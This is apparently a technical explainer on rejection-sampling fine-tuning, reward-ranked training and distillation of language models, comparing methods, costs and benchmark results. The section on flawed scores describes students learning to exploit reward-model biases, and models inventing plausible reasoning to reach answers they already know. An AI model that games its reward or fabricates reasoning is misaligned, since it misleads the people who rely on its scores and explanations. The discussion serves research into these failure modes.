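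Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew up to 100 solutions per problem from a model already trained on human solutions, and discarded any with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic. They kept only one solution for each distinct sequence of equations. ReST, published the same month, uses a reward model and fine-tunes several times on each batch, raising the score threshold each time. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST to ReST-EM, which keeps correct solutions regardless of finer differences in score.

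| Method | Who writes the samples | What the developer keeps | Which model trains on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | The current model, $K$ per prompt | The best-scored response to each prompt | The current model |
| STaR | The current model, one per problem, plus a retry with a hint | Reasoning that reaches the right answer | The original model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan) | A model fine-tuned on human solutions, up to 100 per problem | Correct solutions with distinct equations, plus the human solutions | The original model, once |
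| ReST | The current model, several per prompt | Responses above a rising threshold | The current model |
| ReST-EM | The current model, 32 or 64 per problem | Up to 10 correct solutions per problem | The original model |

Whether each round starts from the original model or the latest one, shown in the last column, can affect how well the result generalizes. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two choices on programming problems. Both did about equally well on the kind of problem in the training data, but restarting did much better on a different programming test. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *B-STAR* that restarting every round doesn't scale to large datasets, and they continue from the latest model.

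### What selection does to the distribution

How far can picking the best of $K$ responses move a model? Suppose we line up every response that the model could write to a prompt, from the lowest score to the highest, and let $u$ be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given point. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $K$ draws lands below $u$ only if all $K$ of them do, which has probability $u^K$, so the density of the best draw is $Ku^{K-1}$. The KL divergence of the selected responses from the model's ordinary ones is then

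$$\int_0^1 Ku^{K-1}\ln\!\big(Ku^{K-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

This is about 0.64 nats for $K=4$, 1.84 for $K=16$ and 3.62 for $K=100$. It grows slowly because each doubling of $K$ adds less than 0.7 nats.

Researchers commonly treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The distribution of the selected output can't be more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original distribution, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The derivation above fails here because it assumes a continuous range of responses, whereas this model produces the same two outputs repeatedly. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, where the same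 text almost never comes up twice.

The same paper shows that the best of $K$ samples beats one fresh sample from the same model at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, because the fresh sample is as likely as any of the others to be the best of the $K+1$. This limit is 80 per cent for $K=4$ and 94 per cent for $K=16$.

Repeating the loop uses samples more efficiently than one large draw. If a student learned the best-of-4 distribution perfectly and the developer then took the best of four samples from that student, the result would match the best of 16, since $(u^4)^4=u^{16}$. The two rounds would need eight draws per prompt instead of 16. Real students learn each round imperfectly, but Singh and colleagues still found that repetition helped. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 40.3 per cent on a test of competition mathematics after one round with three times the usual number of solutions, and 41.9 per cent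 after three ordinary rounds.

### Amplifying what the student can already do

With a correctness check, there may be nothing to select. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one usable solution in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 83 per cent when $p=0.2$ and 8 per cent when $p=0.01$. When $p=0$, no number of attempts helps. A developer who keeps every correct solution also gets 20 times as many from each problem with $p=0.2$ as from each with $p=0.01$ (1.6 against 0.08 on average), so the training data over-represents problems the student finds easy.

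Chaudhry (2026) measured this imbalance in *Is it RL or Data?*, a controlled experiment on counting puzzles with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Hard puzzles made up 34 of the 100 in one training set, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions. Limiting each problem to 10 solutions, as ReST-EM does, is one way to reduce the imbalance. In the extreme case, the model never solves the remaining problems and so gets no training signal from them. Zelikman and colleagues' loop stopped improving for this reason, so they added hints in STaR.

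Ranking a student's own samples thus amplifies what it can already do. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model got a sampled answer right 42.5 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised this to between 51 and 54 per cent. But when the base model had 64 attempts at each puzzle, it already solved 98 of 100, and no trained version did better. (Some of the gain may also have come from tidier formatting. Chaudhry rewarded another copy of the model only for stating an explicit answer, right or wrong, and it reached 60 per cent.)

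Amplification can still improve a model greatly when each round makes new problems solvable. GPT-J, the model in the STaR experiments, started with less than 1 per cent accuracy on two-digit addition, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 per cent of sums with up to five digits right. Singh and colleagues also found that their trained model solved more problems than the base model for every number of attempts tested, although the lead was generally largest for a single attempt. The loop can't teach a method that never appears in any sample and that the student can't build up to from the problems it solves.

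### When the teacher supplies the samples

A teacher model can fill that gap by generating the samples. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta generated candidate responses with only its largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters. Meta then used a reward model to select the best responses and trained the smaller models on them too. The paper calls this distillation but doesn't measure its effect.

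Dong and colleagues measured this on a smaller scale. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a weak open model, started with an average reward of −1.23. RAFT on its own samples raised that to 0.21, and training on the best samples from LLaMA-7B raised it to 0.74. Singh and colleagues similarly found that the small version of PaLM 2 did better when it trained on the large version's correct solutions than on its own, probably because the large version had solved more of the problems. This matches the formula for usable samples, since a stronger model has a higher $p$.

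The extra samples don't have to come from a stronger model to be useful. Yuan and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent by adding the model's own correct solutions to its training data. Pooled solutions from several LLaMA models raised the score to 49.3 per cent. The pool contained about 13 distinct solutions per problem, compared with about five from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the largest model to the pool made almost no difference, so the benefit of pooling seems to have come mostly from variety.

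*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the usual recipe with an outside teacher. A model such as GPT-4 writes, say, ten solutions to each problem, and the developer discards those with wrong answers. If the teacher is right with probability $a$, filtering makes each correct solution $1/a$ times as likely and removes the wrong ones, so the filtered distribution is $-\ln a$ nats from the teacher's own, or 0.22 nats if the teacher is right 80 per cent of the time. The student learns the teacher's methods and style but sees none of its wrong answers. This makes the copy less faithful, but it is usually what the developer wants.

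Developers can filter samples by how useful the reasoning is, as well as by whether the answer is correct. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) concerns systems that predict which item a user will choose next. A teacher writes several reasoning traces for each case, and the developer scores each trace by how much it helps a separate model predict the right item. The developer keeps the most helpful trace, or none if no trace beats a prediction from the user's history alone. This removes reasoning that sounds plausible but doesn't improve the prediction.

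Fine-tuning on filtered samples doesn't always improve the student. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), also about recommendation, trained a separate teacher for each of several domains and merged their verified traces into one dataset. In two of the domains, fine-tuning the student on this dataset often left the accuracy of its top few recommendations unchanged or slightly lower.

### When the teacher supplies the scores

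The teacher can also grade responses that the student writes. Anthropic says that a rival laboratory used Claude in this way. This trains the student toward the responses the teacher rates highly, but gives it no examples of the teacher's own answers.

Choosing one response out of 16 conveys little information, at most four bits, however long the responses are. On-policy distillation scores every token. However, a grader works through any text interface and doesn't need probabilities or a shared vocabulary.

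A general-purpose model can be a decent grader without special training. In the Llama 2 experiments, Meta prompted GPT-4 to choose the better of two responses. GPT-4 predicted human preferences more accurately than the other outside reward models Meta tried, though less accurately than Meta's own, which had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. Such graders can be sensitive to the order of the responses, so Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each pair in both orders and counted contradictory results as ties.

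A developer can use both forms of help in one pipeline:

1. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem. The developer discards the wrong ones, removes near-duplicates and limits the number per problem.
2. The student trains on the remaining solutions.
3. The student writes its own solutions. A checking program or the teacher scores them, and the developer keeps the best.
4. The student trains on its own best solutions, and the last two steps repeat until its score on held-out problems stops rising.

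Suppose there are 1,000 hard problems, and the student solves each with probability 0.01 and the teacher with probability 0.6. With eight attempts at each problem, the student would solve about 77 of them, while the teacher would solve about 974 with four attempts at each. If training on the teacher's solutions then raises the student's probability to 0.2, the student would solve about 832 with eight attempts at each. The student can now learn from its own text, which reduces exposure bias. But if a checking program does the scoring in the third step, the student may resemble the teacher less in later rounds.

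### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reward-ranked fine-tuning doesn't train the student on the responses it rejects. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) lists this among the method's main drawbacks, because a student that keeps making the same error gets no direct signal to stop. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, make well-rewarded responses more likely and also make poorly rewarded ones less likely.

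Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each response with others to the same prompt. Each response's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response out of four is correct, it gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. RAFT would train on the correct one and discard the other three. If all four are wrong, every GRPO weight is zero, so the prompt provides no training signal under either method.

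In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on incorrect responses helps. They trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four new responses to each of 1,024 problems per round. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over three mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
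| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with a correction for stale samples. A student usually takes several training steps on each batch, so after the first step it differs slightly from the model that generated the samples. RAFT++ weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and limits the effect of large ratios. With that change, training only on successful samples came within a point of GRPO on both models.

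RAFT++ even learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The student's entropy had dropped quickly, so it rarely tried anything new. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative examples help keep a model exploring. When they loosened RAFT++'s upper limit on the Llama model, entropy stayed steadier and the method did better in the later rounds. So ignoring failures hurts the method at least partly by reducing variety, and a developer can recover some of that variety by other means.

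Training on more failures doesn't always help, though. In a plain policy-gradient method, which penalises every wrong response, the largest improvement came from dropping prompts for which all the model's responses were wrong. GRPO drops these prompts automatically, and the researchers think this explains most of its advantage over the plain method.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning did much worse in Chaudhry's experiment. GRPO beat it by 8 to 11 percentage points on each of three sets of training puzzles, even though Chaudhry did a 27-run search for good fine-tuning settings and no search for GRPO. The model's most likely answer was correct 67 per cent of the time before training, barely more often after fine-tuning on correct samples, and 74 to 79 per cent of the time after GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard puzzles.

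The two studies are compatible because they tested different versions of the method. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples from the current model every round, over a very large set of problems. Chaudhry drew samples from the base model once, for at most 100 puzzles, and trained on those samples repeatedly. Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry also set no limit on solutions per puzzle, so easy puzzles dominated the training data. The study covered one small model on one artificial task, so the exact gap may not carry over. Still, the version of reward-ranked fine-tuning that takes the least compute, with one batch of samples and one round of training, looks like a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, while the version that nearly matches it has to keep generating new text.

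### Shrinking variety

Ranking can turn a slight preference into a near-total one. Suppose a student answers a question with a list half the time and a paragraph half the time, and the reward model always scores lists a little higher. The best of four responses is a paragraph only if all four are, which happens one time in 16. If the student learns to reproduce that rate exactly and the developer repeats the process, paragraphs fall to one response in 65,536, even though nobody decided they were bad.

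Filtering samples by correctness reduces variety less than ranking them by score, since two correct methods that start out equally common stay so on average. But rare methods can still be lost by chance. A correct approach that the student uses in 1 per cent of its attempts will be missing from 32 samples about 72 per cent of the time, and training then makes the correct approaches that were sampled more likely.

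Zeng and colleagues observed this over nine rounds of training Mistral-7B, another open model, on competition mathematics. The variety of equations in its correct solutions fell sharply. The chance that a batch of attempts contained at least one correct solution rose at first, then fell back almost to the level of a model trained only on the original solutions. Adding a second reward model, which rated every step of the reasoning, largely preserved the variety. Their method, B-STaR, also readjusts the sampling temperature and the score threshold every round.

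Stronger models may produce less varied samples to begin with. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-33B solved the training problems in 89 out of 100 attempts, but those attempts contained fewer than three distinct solutions per problem. Fine-tuning on them left its test accuracy at 54.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 before.

Abilities the scorer doesn't measure can also fade. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's chat model only on samples from the second, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions largely fixed this. But Dong and colleagues found that RAFT kept the variety of words in the model's replies steady, or increased it slightly when they sampled at a temperature of 1. However, measuring word variety wouldn't reveal a loss of distinct ideas or methods.

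### Exploiting flawed scores

Choosing the highest-scoring response selects for quality, but also for responses that the scorer overrates. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 16 responses would then score about 2.5 of these standard deviations above average, but only half of that gain would be in true quality. Random errors still leave some real improvement. A consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, is worse because every round of training teaches the student to exploit it further.

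Dong and colleagues' reward model ranked a quarter of the pairs differently from people, and it scored RAFT's replies higher on average than the replies people had preferred (2.29 against 1.87). On its own, the higher average could mean that RAFT's replies were better or that the reward model overrated them, so the human comparison with PPO is more useful evidence. The researchers point out that RAFT at least lets a developer read the selected responses before training on them, and so catch some exploits early.

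Meta kept a second reward model, trained on other data, as a check on the first, and found no sign that the scores were diverging from human preferences. Meta also compared its Llama chat model with ChatGPT, using its own reward model and GPT-4 as judges. The Llama model scored higher with both, but its lead was larger with Meta's reward model.

Checking programs are also flawed, because they accept wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a student that guesses at random is right 20 per cent of the time, so eight attempts have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer with worthless reasoning. Singh and colleagues tried STaR's hints and saw many more such solutions, presumably because a model that already knows the answer can invent reasoning that leads to it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes two safeguards for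 a model that reasons about images. A language model reads each trace and rejects it if the reasoning is incoherent or repetitive, or if any steps don't fit the picture. The developers also favour questions on which several attempts agree, since a lucky guess is unlikely to recur.

Using the teacher to score samples also passes its errors of judgement on to the student. The student can drift towards whatever the teacher overrates in other models' writing, which may be very different from what the teacher would write.

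## What copying costs and how much skill it transfers

Someone who copies a model through a paid text API has to buy the teacher's responses, filter them and train the student. The responses are the easiest part to price. Four 4,000-token responses to each of 100,000 prompts come to 1.6 billion tokens, which would cost $16,000 at $10 per million.

### A sample budget

A cheaper teacher reduces the cost considerably. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, an October 2026 paper on software agents, prices its teacher at $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written. At those rates, the same responses cost $6,400, or 1.6 cents each.

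Filtering is almost free when a short program can check the answers. If a language model has to read every response in full, that adds 1.6 billion tokens and $1,600. Discarding responses also raises the cost of each usable one, to 3.2 cents before grading if half of them fail.

*s1*, a study described below, reports that training a 32-billion-parameter student on 59,000 worked solutions took 394 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, 200,000 responses would take about 1,335 chip-hours. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek uses for its similar H800 chips.

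| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 400,000 requests of 200 tokens, at $1 per million | $80 |
| Teacher's responses | 1.6 billion tokens, at $4 per million | $6,400 |
| Grading by a language model | 1.6 billion tokens read, at $1 per million | $1,600 |
| Training a 32-billion-parameter student | 1,335 chip-hours, at $2 | $2,670 |
| Total | | $10,750 |

This budget leaves out salaries, prompt design, testing and failed runs, which are common even at good laboratories. For example, DeepSeek's researchers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics.

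Published costs can be misleading for the same reason. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the final training run of s1 at about seven chip-hours, or a few tens of dollars. That run used only 1,000 examples, but the researchers picked them from a pool of 59,029 questions, each with a reasoning trace collected from the teacher. At 4,000 tokens per trace and $4 per million tokens, the traces alone would cost about $940.

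The largest omission is the cost of training the teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the reinforcement learning and related training that produced R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, not counting the pretrained model that DeepSeek started from. Creating the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek later used to train its students took 5,000 of those hours, or $10,000. That is 1.25 cents per example, close to the 1.6 cents in the sample budget.

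A developer who uses reward-ranked fine-tuning without a teacher doesn't buy tokens but still has to generate them. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, each round could produce up to 16.8 million tokens (4,096 responses of up to 4,096 tokens each). A hundred rounds could therefore use about as many tokens as the sample budget, although generating them with a small student is much cheaper than with a large teacher.

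### The first cheap imitations

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They reported spending less than $500 on the data and less than $100 on training. Vicuna, released within weeks, was a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Its developers put the training cost at about $300 and estimated that it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

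Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained student models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, so they didn't have to pay OpenAI for it. They also made a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge.

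About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students closely matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the best-trained student also wrote a list 81 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the original LLaMA and 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. Raters without special knowledge could easily miss the errors. In one example, a student explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a tidy list and a summary, much as ChatGPT had done, but the content was completely wrong.

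Scores on Natural Questions were much less flattering. ChatGPT got 31 per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The broad conversations made both students worse, while the narrow dataset closed more than half of the larger student's gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which used about a thousand times as much text as their fine-tuning. On this view, fine-tuning mostly trains the model to use that knowledge, and examples containing facts the student never learned may even train it to guess. Starting from a larger LLaMA helped much more than adding ChatGPT conversations.

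The table probably exaggerates both effects. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, so a student trained on conversations can be marked wrong for a correct answer, while the narrow dataset trained students to answer in just a few words. The researchers acknowledge that conversational training may conflict with the format of the tests. But the broad conversations didn't improve the students on tests of general knowledge or programming either, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

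### Copying worked solutions

The results were very different in January 2025, when DeepSeek released six student models of R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples for two or three passes, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

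| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
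| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but about two-thirds as high on GPQA and half as high on LiveCodeBench. Scores depended on which model the student started from as well as on its size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size.

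DeepSeek also tested whether a student could have reached these scores without a teacher. The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. At 512 responses per step, the model must have written over five million responses. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 40.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled student scored 72.6 and 57.2 per cent. The distilled student did better on every test they reported, though this comparison doesn't count the compute used to train R1.

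In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger teacher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, while the teacher scored 60.0. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. To choose the examples, they removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning traces.

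Selection seemed to matter a great deal. The student scored only 36.7 per cent on AIME when trained on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the good-quality pool, and 26.7 per cent, the same as before training, when the examples were chosen only for variety. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 per cent, one more correct answer out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000. The researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so it's unclear from AIME whether the extra 58,000 examples helped. But the two students scored within a point of each other on MATH-500 and GPQA, which have more questions.

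Muennighoff and colleagues also list scores for other students with 32 billion parameters.

| Student | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B each used 17,000 examples, but Bespoke-32B had the stronger teacher and scored 20 points higher on competition mathematics. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, 47 times as many, and gained another nine points. At 4,000 tokens per example and $4 per million tokens, the 17,000 examples would cost $272 and the 800,000 would cost $12,800, so most of the improvement is cheap compared with the last nine points.

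Copying long reasoning also makes the student more expensive to run. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens in total. A student that learns to reason at this length can cost much less per token than a conventional model without costing less per answer. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their student's AIME score further, to 56.7 per cent, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, which makes each answer even longer.

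### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

The best direct comparison of costs comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter student model that they had fine-tuned on a teacher model's text, then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, both using only math and programming problems.

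| | Starting student | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Chip-hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

At $2 per chip-hour, reinforcement learning would cost $35,840 and distillation $3,600, and distillation gave better results on all four tests. The teacher's token-by-token scores presumably explain much of the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports an even larger reduction in compute for on-policy self-distillation, which used 50 to 100 times less than GRPO because it needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps, shorter responses and smaller batches.

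The Qwen researchers also argue that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems the student solved at least once rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent after distillation and stayed at 90.0 after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, it rose from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent after distillation and stayed at 83.3 after reinforcement learning. But each test has only 30 problems, so distillation gained one problem on each, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

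Most of the cost of on-policy distillation comes from generating the student's text. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each training step took 868 seconds on two Nvidia B200 chips, or about half a chip-hour. A variant that ran three frozen models instead of a single 4-billion-parameter teacher took only 20 per cent longer, because scoring a finished text is much quicker than generating one. The teacher therefore adds little to the cost, but the method needs the teacher's probabilities, so someone copying a closed model through a text service can't simply buy the same result for $3,600.

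### Agent tasks in 2026

An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine and deciding what to do with the results. Imitating an agent is harder than imitating a single answer, because a bad early decision affects everything that follows.

The pattern from mathematics mostly holds here, though the scores are lower. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on several kinds of agent task. The model's average success rate on tool-use tests was 26.1 per cent after GRPO and 32.1 per cent after a form of on-policy distillation. The gain varied between tests and types of task. Filtering also took a lot of compute, because the student and a teacher both attempted each problem. If a quarter of the student's attempts passed the filters, the developer would have to generate eight attempts, including the teacher's, for each one kept.

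Small students can come fairly close to a modest teacher. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), the teacher was GPT-4o-mini and the student had 1.7 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different sources, the teacher scored 65.2 per cent, a student trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.2, and a student trained with the paper's method, ProD, scored 60.4. On mathematics problems the three scores were 75.2, 63.4 and 67.5. The fine-tuned student sometimes got stuck in a loop of unproductive steps, and ProD made it better at getting out.

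An agent's record can include text that isn't worth imitating, such as the wording of a contract the agent looked up, and a student could waste effort learning to reproduce it. *AgentTune* (2026) leaves retrieved text out of the training loss, so the student learns only the agent's decisions. With this change, a student with half a billion parameters scored 45.8 per cent on a test of contract review, 4.8 points more than when it trained on the whole record.

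A developer can also train a smaller student model to do only part of an agent's work. The agent in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* calls a teacher model to recover from failures. Training a student to make most of the recovery decisions, including proposing repairs, cut the average cost of the teacher from 55 cents to 10 cents per task. These figures exclude the cost of running the student and the rest of the agent.

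*D-Skill* (2026) improves a student model without training it. A language model compares the teacher's and student's attempts at a set of tasks and writes the lessons in a document, which the student reads before each new task. The document for spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28 to produce from 99 examples. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna recovered most of the performance of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.35 cents per task, 8.3 times less than the teacher cost. This saves about 2.6 cents per task, which covers the cost of the document after roughly 130 tasks. A developer who wants cheaper answers on one kind of task might try this before paying for fine-tuning.

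### Why copying worked better after 2023

The student models of 2025 learned from reasoning traces instead of chat replies. A student can apply the method in a trace to new problems, while the answer to a factual question usually helps only with that question.

The starting models were also much better. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that 1,000 examples were enough because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's pretraining data already contained large amounts of reasoning, and fine-tuning only "activates" the ability. Gudibande and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their failures in 2023. If both are right, fine-tuning on a small amount of teacher text mostly brought out abilities the models already had, and Qwen had far more of them than LLaMA. Part of s1's skill would then come from pretraining that Alibaba paid for, which the few tens of dollars spent on s1 do not include.

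The third change was a move to problems with checkable answers. Checking programs made it possible to train R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and to discard many of its bad solutions before student models were trained on them. These checks seem to matter less for the student's own data. Only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in s1's training set were correct, according to the model that graded them. The researchers deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

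These changes happened together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Some of the apparent progress also comes from testing different skills, since the 2023 study mainly measured knowledge and the later ones mainly measured reasoning.

### Gains that don't generalise

*Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base, Alibaba's ordinary chat version and DeepSeek's student of R1.

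| Test | Ordinary chat version | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 18.8 | 72.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 54.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 74.5 | 60.8 |
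| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 63.2 | 31.3 |

The student of R1 is far ahead in mathematics and programming, about level on tests that depend mostly on knowledge, and well behind at using tools and following instructions. The results on knowledge agree with the 2023 study: even 800,000 examples from a much stronger model added few new facts. (The AIME score for the chat version is lower here than the 26.7 in s1, where the researchers took a single answer to each of the 30 problems.)

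Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek, ran the comparison itself. The two models also differ in that only R1's student writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Still, the Multi-IF gap is very large, and the training data is a likely cause. Most of the 800,000 examples contained a single question and answer, and DeepSeek's researchers warn in their paper that this may limit R1's ability in longer conversations. The student would have the same problem, and it did not receive the further training that R1 did.

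Distillation can produce a broader student than this. Alibaba also made its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.2 per cent on Multi-IF and 76.0 on AIME 2024, where it beat the much larger student of R1. A student becomes good at what its training examples cover, so a developer who wants a broad copy has to pay for broad examples. High scores in mathematics are poor evidence that the developer has done so.

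### When the teacher is too strong

A small student can't learn everything a strong teacher can do. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student reached 91 per cent of R1's score, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 36 per cent. The smallest student might have done even worse with a weaker teacher, so these scores don't show that R1 was the wrong choice for it. A researcher would have to train the same student with different teachers to find out.

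In a large-scale study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) trained many pairs of teachers and students from scratch. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and the quality of its teacher. Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, after which the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A small student can therefore learn more from a weaker teacher than from the best one available, and the weaker teacher is also cheaper to run.

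This fits Fang and colleagues' point about calibration, that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to copy. Neither result gives a simple rule for choosing a teacher for reasoning traces, where length and style may also matter. The safest approach is to train the student on a small sample from each of several teachers and compare the results, which adds little cost.

### Who pays for the teacher

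Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation saves compute. If a teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training on text up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it is usually better to use the compute to train the student directly. A student trained with enough data and compute no longer benefits much from a teacher.

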